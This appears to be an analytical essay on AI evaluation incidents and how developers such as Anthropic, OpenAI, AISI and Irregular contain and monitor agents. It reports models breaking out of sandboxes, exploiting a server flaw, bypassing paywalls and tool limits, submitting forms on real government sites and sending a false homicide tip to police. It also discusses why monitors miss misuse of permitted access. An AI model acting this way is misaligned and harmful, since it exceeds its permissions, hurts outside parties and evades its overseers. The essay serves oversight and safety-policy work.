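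Anthropic wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". The change is small but sensible, because the instruction remains correct if the isolation fails. A false claim gives a model that finds itself online a reason to conclude that the internet is part of the simulation, as several models did at Irregular.

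If a monitor raises no alerts during 5,000 runs, the runs may have been clean or the monitor may have crashed. The evaluator can check by deliberately triggering a harmless violation every few hours. OpenAI is adding automated probes of this kind to check whether its controls work. Anthropic does not mention such a test in the practices it has published for partners.

Anthropic's practices also require an alert to "a human" without specifying whether that person works for the evaluator or the developer. The evaluator can switch off the machines, while the developer knows the model better and may have seen the same behaviour elsewhere. Both should get the alert, and the set-up document would be a natural place to name the contacts and who has authority to stop the test.

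These rules do not cover partner companies that use Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Those companies also use the model without cyber safeguards, but they are not running evaluations. Anthropic was still developing separate practices for them at the end of August.

### Anthropic takes its internal tests offline

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases from the review it had begun in July. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

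- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that a site had restricted to people with an access token or to paying users;
- getting around the limits of Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

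The company considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins it reported in July and September, and says that those found so far had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for most of the behaviour described, but less so for a false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because officers may spend hours on such a tip. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists the tip among the cases.

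Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) and *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) report the same decision. According to Сизов, Anthropic also said that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use.

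The agents' tasks required them to find things online, so their internet connection was supposed to be open. This makes the cases harder to prevent than those at Irregular. A monitor that looks for escapes or unexpected internet access would probably miss a model filling in a web form in a test that allows browsing. Anthropic's August scan of internal tests looked for models that had broken or slipped through the sandbox, so it was also poorly suited to finding misuse of permitted access.

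AISI had the same problem in July, when its agents misused a connection it had given them. Anthropic removed internet access without first building a monitor for every kind of misuse. The monitoring now has to be good enough to justify restoring that access.

The decision applies to evaluations, although the disclosure also covers internal use. An employee's agent may need the live web to do its work, so internal use still depends on monitoring, which is mostly offline. The August practices allow internet access in individual cases for tests that partners run.

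### How realistic a test has to be

Irregular argues for keeping some internet access because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it is less realistic and can understate what a model would let an attacker do. A developer that relied on such a test might release the model with safeguards that are too weak. On this view, a sealed test can also harm outsiders, though the harm would come later and nobody would trace it back to the test.

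This argument is serious and probably applies most to long scenarios like those Irregular builds. A real intruder looks up employees, rents servers, opens accounts and reads about software flaws published last week. An agent that can do none of this may fail at a step that a human criminal using the same model would find easy.

But a tester can supply much of what an agent would get from the internet while keeping it offline. The tester can provide local copies of software packages and web pages saved beforehand. The fictional company can have a fictional website and staff directory inside the practice network. Accounts on real services and contact with real people are much harder to imitate, and they caused the worst behaviour in AISI's test.

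A local copy can hint at the intended solution, and it can also give an agent a way out of the sandbox, as OpenAI's package server did. A tester who replaces the internet with a shared service has to secure that service as carefully as the sandbox.

Sealing tests by default does not rule out exceptions. Anthropic's condition for an exception in a partner's test is whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt runs in which a model leaves its declared scope. What counts as "reliably" depends heavily on how often models do this. If N runs take place, b is the share in which an agent goes out of scope, r is the share of those that the monitor detects and t is the share of detections that come early enough to prevent harm, then the expected number of harmful runs is at most

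N · b · (1 − r · t)

It is an upper limit because some out-of-scope runs do no harm. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include about 209 such runs, and a system that stopped 95% of them in time would let about ten through. The system would have to stop more than 99.5% of them for the expected number that get through to fall below one. At Irregular's rate of at most one in 10,000, the expected number in 1,000 runs is below one even without a monitor, but a tester who repeats the test across several models and many releases will still see breaches.

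Clear instructions and solvable tasks should make b much lower than it was at AISI. Testers can estimate b before giving a model live internet access by running it against a simulated internet, as AISI's researchers later did with their simulated hacking challenges. A model that attacks a simulated third party in half of its runs is a bad candidate for live access, regardless of which monitor the tester has.

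The two sides are closer than the argument about realism suggests. Irregular asks for "controlled" access and says it is critical only "at times", while Anthropic allows exceptions for partners. AISI wants finer controls that keep the realism its tests need. They still disagree mainly about who has to prove what. If tests are sealed by default, the tester has to show that an internet connection is necessary and that the monitoring is good enough. That seems right after a summer in which nobody noticed most of the breaches for weeks and the people at risk had never agreed to take part in a test.

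However, a sealed test must actually be cut off from the internet. A tester who believes that a test is sealed may see less need to watch it, and OpenAI's evaluation and Anthropic's tests at Irregular were all supposed to be offline.

### Whether better detection would settle it

Some of the people running these tests doubt that monitoring can keep up with the models. AISI's account of its own incident supports this doubt, since its judgement of the risk lagged behind what models could do. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but that this may change as models get stronger. AISI's December finding that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor adds to this concern.

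The incidents are weaker evidence for this view than they look. In most of them, no live monitor was checking the agents' reasoning or actions, so the agents' capabilities had not outpaced detection methods. Organisations were slow to install monitors and to revise old decisions about risk, which they can fix faster than researchers can invent new detection methods. The delays in Anthropic's review are more worrying. The company began searching in July and was still disclosing newly found behaviour in October, after publishing two sets of incident reports and a list of improvements.

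Another objection is that detection, even when it works, comes too late. Anthropic writes that containment and monitoring do not address why a model took a dangerous action. To study one possible cause, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

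The experiment shows that faulty training tasks can produce this behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, whose training included far fewer such tasks by design. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause. To address the same problem, OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and either asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training tasks in which models have to stay within their permissions even after finding exposed credentials.

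A developer still needs monitoring to find out whether such training worked, because a model that behaves well in a simulation may behave differently once it has a real internet connection and a task it cannot solve.
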